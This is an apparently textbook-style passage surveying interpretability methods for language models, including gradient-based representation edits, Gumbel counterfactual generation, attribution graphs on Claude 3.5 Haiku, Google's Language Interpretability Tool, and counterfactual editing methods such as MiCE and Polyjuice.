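AlterRep works only with linear classifiers. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used gradients, which also allow nonlinear probes. They trained a probe $f_p$ to predict a sentence's grammatical structure from the model's vectors $z$, chose a different structure $p$, and repeatedly adjusted the vectors to reduce the probe's error on it:

$$z'\leftarrow z'-\eta\,\nabla_{z'}L\big(f_p(z'),\,p\big)$$

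where $L$ measures the error and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The probe stays the same while the vectors change.

Tucker and colleagues chose sentences with two valid readings, so that editing BERT's vectors towards either one wouldn't force a mistake. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling", "were" fits if she saw both fall, and "was" fits if "the dog was falling" is a separate statement. Editing the vectors towards the first reading raised the probability of plural verbs. This worked with probes for the distance between two words in the grammatical tree, but not with probes for a word's depth in the tree. A three-layer distance probe worked best. BERT therefore seems to use something like tree distance.

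In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, the same kinds of probe recovered grammatical structure well, but the edits had little consistent effect on the answers. Information that one model uses may therefore be present but unused in another. The size of the edit is harder to control with the gradient method than with AlterRep, where a single number, $\alpha$, controls it.

### Turning an edited vector back into text

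An edited vector is hard to inspect, because nobody can read off what else has changed. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, convert it back into text. Let $\text{enc}$ be an encoder that turns a passage $s$ into a vector, and $f$ the edit. The counterfactual text is

$$s'=\text{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\text{enc}(s))\big)$$

No exact inverse exists, so a trained language model generates a candidate text from the vector. It then encodes the candidate, compares the result with the target vector and revises the text, repeating these steps several times.

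Avitan and colleagues edited the gender of the person in short biographies. One of their edits, MiMiC, shifts the vectors of one gender to match the mean and covariance of those of the other. Human annotators perceived 82% of the edited female biographies as about men, compared with 3% of the originals. They perceived 86% of the edited male biographies as about women, compared with 10% of the originals.

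The edit also changed more than names and pronouns in the texts. When it turned male doctors into women, "Dr." often became "Ms", and when it turned women into men, words such as "developer" became more common. MiMiC changes everything that differs on average between the two groups of biographies, so an edit meant to change gender also affects words about occupations that are more common in one group.

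But some of the changes come from the conversion itself, which can alter dates and places or paraphrase a sentence even without an edit. Avitan and colleagues therefore compared the word frequencies with those in texts converted without an edit, though they say this doesn't fully separate the two causes. The method is useful for seeing what an edit did to a representation, but finding out whether a model relies on those features requires another test.

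### Gumbel counterfactuals: keeping the same random draws

A related problem occurs when a language model generates text after an intervention. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so two runs can differ even if nothing in the model has changed. Vig avoided this in the doctor and nurse example by always taking the most probable token, but people don't normally generate text from language models that way.

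Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, separate the random part from the rest. They add a random number to each token's logit and choose the token with the largest sum:

$$w_t=\arg\max_{w}\big(\ell_t(w)+u_t(w)\big)$$

Here $\ell_t(w)$ is the logit of token $w$ at step $t$, and $u_t(w)$ is noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. The probability that a token has the largest sum $\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)$ is exactly its softmax probability. The counterfactual text comes from adding the same noise to the changed model's logits.

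Suppose the logits for "Paris", "Rome" and "Vienna" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and the noise is 0.3, 0.5 and −0.4. The sums are 2.3, 1.5 and −0.4, so the model writes "Paris", which has the highest sum. An intervention changes the logits to 0.5, 2.0 and 0.0. With the same noise, the sums are 0.8, 2.5 and −0.4, so the model writes "Rome". Wherever an intervention doesn't change the logits, the same noise gives the same token as before.

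For a text that already exists, the noise is usually unknown. The program can draw noise that fits the text, because each token in it must have had the largest sum. It first draws the winning sum, then draws the sums of all other tokens conditional on their being smaller, and subtracts the logits to get the noise.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects. One intervention, MEMIT, edited the weights of GPT-2 XL so that the model would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. If the edit affected only that fact, the model would continue unrelated sentences, such as random ones from Wikipedia, exactly as before. Instead, 10% to 15% of the text changed, as measured by edit distance (how much of one text must change to produce the other). The other interventions they tested, which included steering a model towards truthfulness and training it to follow instructions, changed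 more of the text.

The edit distance doesn't measure the number of separate side effects, because one changed token alters the context for everything after it. Some further changes may also be appropriate. The original model wrote that Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308, while the edited model wrote that Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. Both statements are false, but a different founder is a reasonable consequence of moving the museum to Rome.

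The counterfactual also depends on an assumption about how tokens are randomly chosen. Other sampling procedures can give each token the same probability as the Gumbel version does but produce different counterfactual texts. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel version by its simplicity and its long use in research on human choices. The problem disappears if the program generates the original text with Gumbel noise and saves that noise.

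### Attribution graphs: a substitute model with readable features

Researchers who use AlterRep must choose a property in advance and collect examples of it. Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant for cases where researchers don't yet know which properties matter. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build and test them.

A Transformer's own neurons make poor building blocks because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the feed-forward blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of a large number of features, each of which is active on only a few tokens. A feature reads a token's vector at one layer and can add to the output of the feed-forward block in that layer and all later ones:

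$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big)\qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the output of the original block. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty on active features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

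To find out what a feature represents, researchers read passages where it is most active and look at which output tokens it promotes. They then label it by hand, for example as "Texas".

For an 18-layer test model, the substitute's most probable next token matched the original's in only 50% of cases. The test used prompts that the original had answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms, called error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also fix the attention weights at the values that the original model computed. The outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt, although the substitute may still reach them differently.

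### From features to an interactive graph

The attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the value

$$e_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the rate at which it changes the input to $t$. An edge is therefore a gradient×input score between two features. Because the attention weights are fixed and the features replace the nonlinear blocks, the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

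To measure influence along paths of several steps, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they sum to one. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence is

$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\cdots$$

Attention rollout multiplies matrices in a similar way, but with attention weights. Suppose "Texas" gets 0.6 of its input from "Dallas", and the output gets 0.5 from "Texas" and 0.1 directly from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" on the output is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4.

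The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A program removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive display. Users can click a node to inspect its feature, follow its connections towards the input or the output, and collect important nodes in a smaller graph. They can also combine features with similar roles into one box, called a supernode.

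This grouping depends on human judgement. For a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped these features because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. No automatic method they tried was good enough to replace manual grouping.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

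The graph contains both routes. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group then combine to activate "say Austin" features. The other route leads directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting the features' activations to a negative multiple of their normal values.

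- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected the features that promote capitals. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals and those for "say Austin", while "Texas" stayed largely the same.
- Suppressing the features that promote capitals led the model to give answers that were not capitals.

In the strongest test, the researchers replaced the model's representation of Texas with one of California. They first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppression can change an answer by disrupting the model, but disruption would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers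 had inserted. They sometimes needed a stronger intervention when they inserted places that were not US states.

A saliency method might correctly give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital", which would be useful for ranking the input words. But it could not reveal the intermediate step, "Texas", because that word isn't in the prompt.

Other tests matched the graph less closely. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph suggested that one route computes the last digit and others the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model output 91. The results supported the separation between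 last digit and approximate size, but the explanation of how the model gets the last digit was incomplete.

### How far the graphs can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they write that this impression is hard to quantify. They chose the published examples from the successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas example therefore shows that the model can take an intermediate step, but not how often it does.

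Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by comparing the influence of one feature on another, according to the graph, with the actual effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are large. Predicting the full result of an intervention was harder. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the substitute and original models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

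Some interventions on features are also less independent tests of the graph than they seem. The researchers hold the model at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, which is another reason to give weight to the answer "Sacramento".

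The error nodes leave gaps in the graph because nobody can interpret them and they have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. Cross-layer features can also hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a substitute model with separate features in each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the "Copenhagen" features into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid this interaction.

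These gaps matter if someone uses the graphs to check a model for deception or hidden goals. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the relevant computation, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

The graphs also show what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the attention weights. Their interventions wouldn't detect this effect either, because they hold attention fixed. To test whether a word acts through attention, researchers would have to let the weights change, as Vig and colleagues did when they transferred a head's attention weights from one sentence to another.

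## The Language Interpretability Tool: editing text beside a saliency map

AlterRep and attribution graphs require access to a model's internal states, but many questions about a model can be answered by changing only its input. The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Google released in 2020, puts a saliency map and a text editor in the same browser window. Users can see which words score highly, change one of them and compare the predictions. One of LIT's developers was Bastings, who had joined Filippova in arguing for saliency methods.

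Wexler and Tenney (2020) explained in their launch announcement, *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, that people studying a model often had to combine several techniques, each with its own software. One of their screenshots shows a film review that a classifier mislabelled. According to the saliency map, the word "laughable" had raised the score for "positive". A user can check this immediately in LIT by replacing the word with "ridiculous".

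### From one example to a dataset

Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, described a set of linked displays that users can combine in any order. A typical analysis has five steps:

1. Find examples worth examining, for instance by searching the dataset for a word or selecting the model's errors.
2. View the saliency map for one example.
3. Edit the text, or let a program generate variants of it.
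4. Compare the original and the variant side by side. LIT duplicates its displays, so the user sees both predictions and both maps.
5. Check the pattern over the dataset by computing the model's accuracy on a chosen group of examples.

*Components and Features*, the documentation from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, says the tool includes both maps and edits because saliency maps offer quick insight into a single prediction, while a controlled change to the input is the best way to answer many questions about behaviour.

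LIT includes several of the saliency methods already described, such as integrated gradients. It also includes LIME, which removes words at random and fits a linear formula to the results, much as ContextCite does with sentences.

### Negation in a film review

Tenney and colleagues used LIT to test how well a BERT classifier handles negation. They searched a set of sentences from film reviews for the word "not" and found 56, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. To see whether this success was robust, they looked at the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The saliency maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important, so they edited each word in turn. The table shows the classifier's predictions.

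| | "the ultimate" | "the worst" |
|---|---|---|
| With "not" | Negative | Mildly positive |
| Without "not" | Strongly positive | Not reported |

The map indicated that the two words mattered, and the edits showed what happened when particular words replaced them. The edits also gave some evidence of how the two words interact, which a map with one score per word can't show.

Suppose the three reported sentences score −2 ("not the ultimate"), 1 ("not the worst") and 4 ("the ultimate"), with positive numbers for positive reviews. If "not" subtracted a fixed amount, that amount would be 6, the difference between the two "ultimate" sentences. "It's the worst depression-era gangster movie" would then score 1 + 6 = 7, higher than "the ultimate". This is implausible, so "not" probably changes the effect of the word that follows. Running the classifier on this fourth sentence, which is missing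 from the reported examples, would test this directly, since a classifier that handles negation properly should give it a strongly negative score.

Even a complete table would cover only one sentence. "Not the worst" is a common phrase, and the classifier may have learned it as a unit. Other sentences might put "not" further from the adjective, or use "hardly" or "never" instead. The edits also don't show how the classifier combines the words internally.

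The perfect score on 56 sentences is limited evidence that the classifier handles negation. A classifier that treated "not" as a mildly negative word could also do well if most of these sentences were negative. The score is also compatible with a true error rate of about 5%. In a later version of the demonstration, Google PAIR's *Exploring a Sentiment Classifier*, the search found 67 sentences with "not", and a BERT classifier got 91% of them right, making about six errors. A more demanding test would be to delete "not" from every sentence and examine those where the prediction hardly changed.

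### Replacing "actress" with "actor"

Saliency methods sometimes disagree about whether a word supports a label. Google PAIR's tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* gives the example of a negative review that mentions an actress's performance. Integrated gradients gave "actress" and "her" positive scores, meaning the words supported the negative label. LIME gave them small negative scores.

The tutorial tests the classifier for gender bias by replacing "actress" with "actor" and "her" with "his". The prediction stays negative with about the same confidence, so the performer's gender makes little difference in this review.

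The swap doesn't show which map was right, because the methods make different comparisons. LIME compares "actress" with a missing word, and integrated gradients compares it with a baseline. Both also remove the information that the sentence is about a performer. The swap keeps that information and changes only the gender, so it is the better test for sexism. A saliency map is still useful here for finding words worth swapping. It also showed that "hampered" and "plot" influenced this prediction more than the gendered words did.

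### Pronouns and occupations

Vig's doctor and nurse example compared two pronouns in a single prompt, and LIT can make the same comparison over a dataset. Tenney and colleagues used Winogender. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced this dataset to test systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its sentences come in sets that differ only in the gender of the pronoun. Each sentence mentions someone by occupation and another person, and its meaning makes clear which of them the pronoun refers to. In "The technician told the customer that they could pay with cash", an example from Google PAIR's *Gender Bias in Coreference*, the pronoun refers to the customer.

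Tenney and colleagues selected sentences in which the pronoun refers to someone in an occupation where fewer than 25% of US workers are women. The model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time. Since changing the pronoun doesn't change the right answer, a model without gender bias should do about equally well on both.

The gap between these two percentages could arise because the model associates particular occupations with men, or because it is bad at resolving "she" in every sentence. To distinguish these explanations, a user would select occupations held mostly by women and check whether the gap reverses. The figures are also imprecise, because Winogender has only 120 templates and this selection uses a fraction of them.

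The evidence of bias comes from comparing accuracy across pronouns. A saliency map for one of these sentences could show that the pronoun influenced the answer, but that would be true of almost any working model, biased or not, since the task is to resolve the pronoun.

### Generating variants automatically

Writing edits by hand is slow, so LIT includes programs that generate variants:

- *The word replacer* makes a substitution chosen by the user, such as "terrible" for "great", in one example or throughout the dataset.
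- *Back-translation* translates a text into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase. A large change in the prediction suggests that the model depends on the exact wording.
- *The scrambler* puts the words in random order. If the prediction stays the same, word order may have had little to do with it.
- *HotFlip*, an adversarial method, uses gradients to look for a few token substitutions that change the prediction.
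- *Ablation Flip* tries to change the prediction by removing tokens. It doesn't need gradients, so it also works on classifiers whose internals are inaccessible.

A changed prediction can be correct. Replacing "great" with "terrible" should make a positive review negative, whereas a paraphrase should not change the label. LIT therefore lets users correct the labels of generated examples before adding them to the dataset. It also records which original each variant came from, so users can review the pairs.

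The generator panel can also retrieve existing texts. Tenney and colleagues used this to investigate an error by T5, a Transformer that was summarising news articles. T5 had written that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". They retrieved the 25 training examples most similar to this one by comparing vectors from the half of T5 that generates the output. The word "captain" appeared 34 times in them, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. They took this as a sign that training had given T5 a strong tendency towards the phrase. The search found only similar examples, and showing that they caused the error would require training T5 without them.

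Tenney and colleagues list several limits of LIT. The interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once, and they recommended other tools for larger datasets. LIT evaluates finished models and isn't directly useful for monitoring training. It works with any model that a Python program can run, but users have to write more code for methods that manipulate parts of the model, such as integrated gradients. LIT's generators and editor change the input, so they can't locate an effect in a particular attention head, which causal mediation analysis can do.

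### Sequence Salience: finding the part of a prompt to edit

A generative model's prompt can contain instructions, worked examples and documents that run to thousands of tokens, and a map that colours each token separately is hard to read at that length. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues therefore added a display to LIT that groups tokens into words, sentences, lines or paragraphs (*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, 2024). The user selects part of the model's output, and the display colours the preceding text according to its influence on that part.

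If $T$ is the set of selected output tokens $y_t$, the program first computes how improbable they were:

$$L=-\sum_{t\in T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$, including the prompt. The score of a segment $S$ is then the sum of its tokens' gradient lengths:

$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\lVert\nabla_{x_i}L\rVert_2$$

Users can choose gradient×input instead. Both are fast enough for interactive use.

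Adding up token scores favours long segments. A paragraph of 40 tokens scoring 0.02 each gets 0.8, while a phrase of four tokens scoring 0.1 each gets 0.4. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this bias but report that important segments were still easy to spot in their examples. With gradient×input, positive and negative scores within a sentence can also cancel out, so an influential sentence may look unimportant.

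The main example is a prompt for recommending dishes. It contains three worked examples, each with a diner's likes and dislikes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. In one, the diner dislikes onions and this appears in the analysis of onion soup, but the recommendation is "You have to try it." The developer then asks about quiche Lorraine for someone who can't eat eggs. Gemma, an open model from Google, writes that the dish contains eggs but calls it "worth trying".

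Google PAIR's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a tutorial based on the same case, shows how a developer can find the mistake:

1. Select the recommendation in Gemma's output.
2. Group the prompt by paragraph. Of the three worked examples, the one about onion soup has the most influence.
3. Switch to sentences. Within that example, the analysis scores highest.
4. Read the surrounding lines and notice that the recommendation contradicts the analysis.
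5. Correct the recommendation and run the model again. Gemma now gives a suitable answer.

The map showed the developer where to read but did not identify the error. The highest-scoring line in the example was the correct analysis. The prompt's opening instruction scored even higher, and it needed no correction either. The evidence that the faulty recommendation mattered comes from the last step.

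Testing the worked examples by deleting each of their 15 lines in turn would take 15 more runs, and the developer would still have to notice what was wrong with the influential lines. But a careful reader could also find the mistake in such a short prompt without a saliency map. The map should help more with long prompts, though the case studies don't measure how much time it saves.

The tutorial continues with two more edits. The first moves a set of principles, such as being clear about dietary restrictions, from before the worked examples to after them. The second removes calculator annotations from the prompt for an arithmetic problem, which Gemma had set up correctly but answered with $995 instead of $895. The developer suspected that the annotations were distracting the model. The table compares the effects of the edits on the map and the output.

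| Edit | Change in the saliency map | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the onion soup recommendation | Hardly any | From unsuitable to suitable |
| Move the principles | Large | Slightly shorter, similar recommendation |
| Remove the calculator annotations | More focus on the relevant numbers | Still the wrong answer |

In the first row, Gemma may rely on the worked examples just as much after the correction, but their content now leads to a suitable answer. In the third row, the edit produces a more sensible-looking map but another wrong answer. A developer who judged prompts by their maps would have approved that edit. Tenney and colleagues write that most saliency methods do not causally predict a model's behaviour, and they recommend using the maps as a heuristic for deciding what to try next.

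### The project in 2026

LIT now stands for Learning Interpretability Tool. Posts on Google PAIR's mailing list for the project, *lit-annoucements*, used the old name in April 2021 and the new one in December 2022. Between those dates, the developers extended the tool to tables and images.

The software remains available, but development appears to have slowed. The latest release on PyPI, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), is dated 20 December 2024. In March 2026, Google PAIR's code repository, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still described the project as under active development by a small team. Google's advice for developers, *Prompt debugging with LIT*, still recommended the tool in June 2026.

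As of 2024, Sequence Salience worked without extra code on Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2. Other models need a wrapper that gives LIT their gradients. Companies that offer a model only through an online service generally don't provide gradients, but their users can still connect the service to LIT, edit prompts and compare the answers. LIME can produce a saliency map without gradients, but in LIT it works only for models that output a label or a number.

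## MiCE, Polyjuice and prompt counterfactuals: searching for the edit that changes the output

Most edits in LIT start with a change the user has in mind. A program can instead start from a desired output and search for a small edit that produces it. LIT's HotFlip and Ablation Flip do this, but the edited text can be unnatural. Other methods use a language model to write the edits so that the text still reads naturally.

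### MiCE

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) starts from the observation that people usually explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. In one example, a model reads a letter and answers a multiple-choice question about how Ann and her children will travel. The writer promises to meet Ann at the train station, and the model chooses "by train". To explain why it didn't choose "on foot", MiCE replaces "the train station" with "your home on foot" and, in the next sentence, "town" with "house". The model then chooses "on foot". Explaining why it didn't choose "by car" would lead to a different edit.

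MiCE first trains an editor, a version of T5, on texts with known labels:

1. For each text, compute the gradient of the label's logit with respect to each token, and mask between 20% and 55% of the tokens, starting with the largest gradients.
2. Give the editor the label and the masked text, and train it to restore the missing words. It learns which words go with which label.

To explain a prediction, MiCE then searches for an edit:

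1. Mask a share of the tokens, again by gradient, and put the desired label in front of the text. The editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways.
2. Run the model on the results. If one has the desired label, try masking less of the text, and otherwise try masking more. MiCE tests four shares between 0% and 55%.
3. If no edit works, keep the three that gave the desired label the highest probability and edit them further, for up to three rounds.

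So MiCE uses a saliency method to decide where to edit and a counterfactual test to decide whether the edit worked.

Ross and colleagues measured the flip rate, which is the share of texts for which MiCE found a successful edit, and the size of the edit:

$$\text{size}=\frac{\text{words inserted, deleted or substituted}}{\text{words in the original}}$$

The table gives both for three tasks.

| Version | Film reviews | Newsgroup topics | Reading questions |
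|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100%, size 0.17 | 99.2%, size 0.26 | 91.5%, size 0.33 |
| Editor trained with random masking | 100%, size 0.26 | 96.8%, size 0.38 | 79.9%, size 0.44 |
| Editor without this training | 99.5%, size 0.36 | 94.1%, size 0.42 | – |

Flip rate alone is not very informative, since a program allowed to rewrite half a review can nearly always change its label. The gradients and the training mainly allow the program to change the label with smaller edits.

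One edit exposed a shortcut in the film review classifier. Changing "7/10" to "4/10" at the end of a review full of praise turned the prediction negative. Ross and colleagues then examined the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. Among edits towards "negative", the tokens that MiCE removed most disproportionately included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". This supports the idea that the classifier relies on ratings, but it doesn't show how often, because they had selected the reviews that a tiny edit could flip. Changing only the rating in every review that has one would give an estimate. A saliency map might also have highlighted "7/10", but it would not have shown that a lower rating could outweigh all the praise.

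The search is slow, taking about 15 seconds for a 230-token review. The edit it finds may not be the smallest possible, and may even include unnecessary changes.

### Inputs unlike the training data

If a model's output changes when a program blanks or garbles a word, the word may have mattered, or the model may be reacting unpredictably to text unlike anything in its training data. Zhang and Nanda suspected a similar problem when adding noise to the embeddings gave different results from swapping words.

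Ross and colleagues wanted fluent edits to rule out the second reason. They measured fluency by masking each token in turn and recording a language model's loss in predicting it. They then divided the average loss for the edited text by that for the original. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally predictable, and MiCE's edits averaged 0.97 to 0.98. But an average over a whole review could easily hide one odd phrase.

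A fluent replacement also changes what the test measures, which becomes the difference between two words. Suppose a classifier scores "A great story" at 0.9, the same text with "great" blanked at 0.6, and "A dull story" at 0.1. Swapping "great" for "dull" lowers the score by 0.8, but 0.5 of that is the difference between "dull" and a blank. To measure how much "great" contributed by itself, a developer still needs a baseline without the word, as in occlusion or integrated gradients.

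### Polyjuice

MiCE generates edits for one model and one desired label. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) separates generating edits from choosing among them. It uses GPT-2, trained on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, to turn a sentence into variants. The user can mark where to edit the sentence and pick one of eight types of change. For "A dog is embraced by the woman", negation gives "A dog is not embraced by the woman", a change of quantity gives "Three dogs are embraced by the woman", and a word swap replaces "embraced" with "attacked". A filter removes variants to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original.

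Crowd workers judged that a native speaker would probably write 76% to 86% of the variants, depending on the dataset. That is good enough when people check the output, but an automatic test without that check would include many awkward sentences.

Wu and colleagues also had people label variants with the correct answer and kept those whose answer differed from the original's. On these variants, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.9% for a sentiment classifier and from 91.6% to 72.3% for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Labelling the variants took about 70% less effort than writing them by hand.

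Unlike MiCE, Polyjuice can also reveal errors where the output stays the same after an edit. In Wu and colleagues' opening example, a classifier labels "It is great for kids" as positive, and a saliency method marks "great" and "kids" as important. But the classifier also wrongly labels "It is scary for kids" and "It is great for no one" as positive. A search that stops only when the label changes would discard both sentences.

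The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that people in Polyjuice's human study could not predict how the model would behave on the edited texts. The edits therefore revealed behaviour that people didn't expect. This result doesn't show whether seeing the edits helps people predict the model's behaviour on new texts.

Another objection in the survey is that Polyjuice may not explain a particular model, because that model is used only to filter the edits, not to write them. This seems too strong, since a counterfactual test depends on how the model responds, regardless of how the edit was written. The real drawback is that Polyjuice may never propose the edit that would change the output, whereas MiCE uses the model's gradients to search for it.

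### Edits that change several things at once

Language models that write fluent edits often change more than necessary. One of Wu and colleagues' training pairs turns "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for children". Their program categorises this as negation, because that change affects the meaning most, but the edit also replaces "kids" with "children". If a classifier labels the two sentences differently, either change could be responsible, or both together. Testing "It is not great for kids" and "It is great for children" separately would show which.

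MiCE's edit to the letter is harder to interpret. It removes the train station, mentions a home and inserts "on foot", the exact wording of the desired answer. The model may have inferred that Ann's hosts would walk, or just matched the phrase. One could test this by keeping the station and adding a sentence such as "My husband goes to work on foot." If the answer still changed, the model would probably be matching words.

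Undoing parts of an edit shows which parts are necessary, but testing every combination is impractical, as is deleting every possible group of words. Deletion avoids the problem of added words but makes the text less natural.

### Five methods compared

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five methods of editing text to change a BERT classifier's label. HotFlip uses gradients to choose substitutions, whether or not they make sense. CLOSS chooses only among words that are plausible in context according to a language model. The other methods are Polyjuice and two versions of FIZLE, which prompts GPT-4 Turbo for an edit. The "naive" version requests the edit directly, while the "guided" version first asks which words are important.

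The evaluation used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 1,000 question–sentence pairs, for which the classifier predicts whether the sentence answers the question. Similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts a text. A perplexity of 100 means that, on average, GPT-2's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

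| Method | Film: flip rate | Film: similarity | Film: perplexity | Questions: flip rate | Questions: similarity | Questions: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

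The gradient-based methods changed the label more reliably on the question task, while the language models wrote more natural text on both tasks. McAleese and Keane recommend combining the two approaches. MiCE, which they did not test, already does this to some extent.

Polyjuice's flip rate is low partly because it isn't designed to produce a new label. Its low perplexity should also be interpreted with some caution, because Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2, the model used to measure perplexity.

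GPT-4 Turbo flipped the labels of most film reviews without access to the classifier, probably because any fluent speaker knows how to make a review negative. Its edits mostly failed on the question task, but some of these failures may reveal classifier errors. If an edit stopped a sentence from answering the question and the label stayed the same, the classifier was wrong. CLOSS changed 99% of the labels with very small edits, some of which may have left the correct label unchanged. The flip rate doesn't distinguish an edit that reveals sensible behaviour from one that exploits an error.

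### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

A generative model has no label to flip, and the same prompt can produce a different text each time. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) adapted the search to this case in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They run a prompt many times, use a classifier to score each output for a property such as toxicity, and look for parts of the prompt whose removal lowers the overall score.

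Let $y_1,\dots,y_N$ be $N$ outputs sampled from prompt $S$, and $C(y)$ the classifier's rating. If the score is an average, it is

$$F(S)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}C(y_k)$$

The user sets a threshold $t$. An explanation is a set of words $E$ such that $F(S\setminus E)<t$, where $S\setminus E$ is the prompt without those words, and no smaller subset of $E$ achieves this.

GPT-2 generated 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", and their average sentiment was negative. Removing "horrible" raised the average above zero, so "horrible" counts as an explanation if the threshold is zero. Many of the new stories were still negative, so a user who wanted almost no negative stories would need a different score and might find no explanation.

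The search works as follows:

1. Score the original prompt, and stop if it does not exceed the threshold.
2. Replace each word in turn with underscores, generate new outputs and score them.
3. Report every word whose removal is enough by itself, up to a limit of five explanations.
4. If there is room for more, try combinations of the remaining words, beginning with the smallest. Skip any combination that contains an explanation already found.
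5. Stop at five explanations or after 60 seconds.

For long prompts, the program can mask whole sentences instead.

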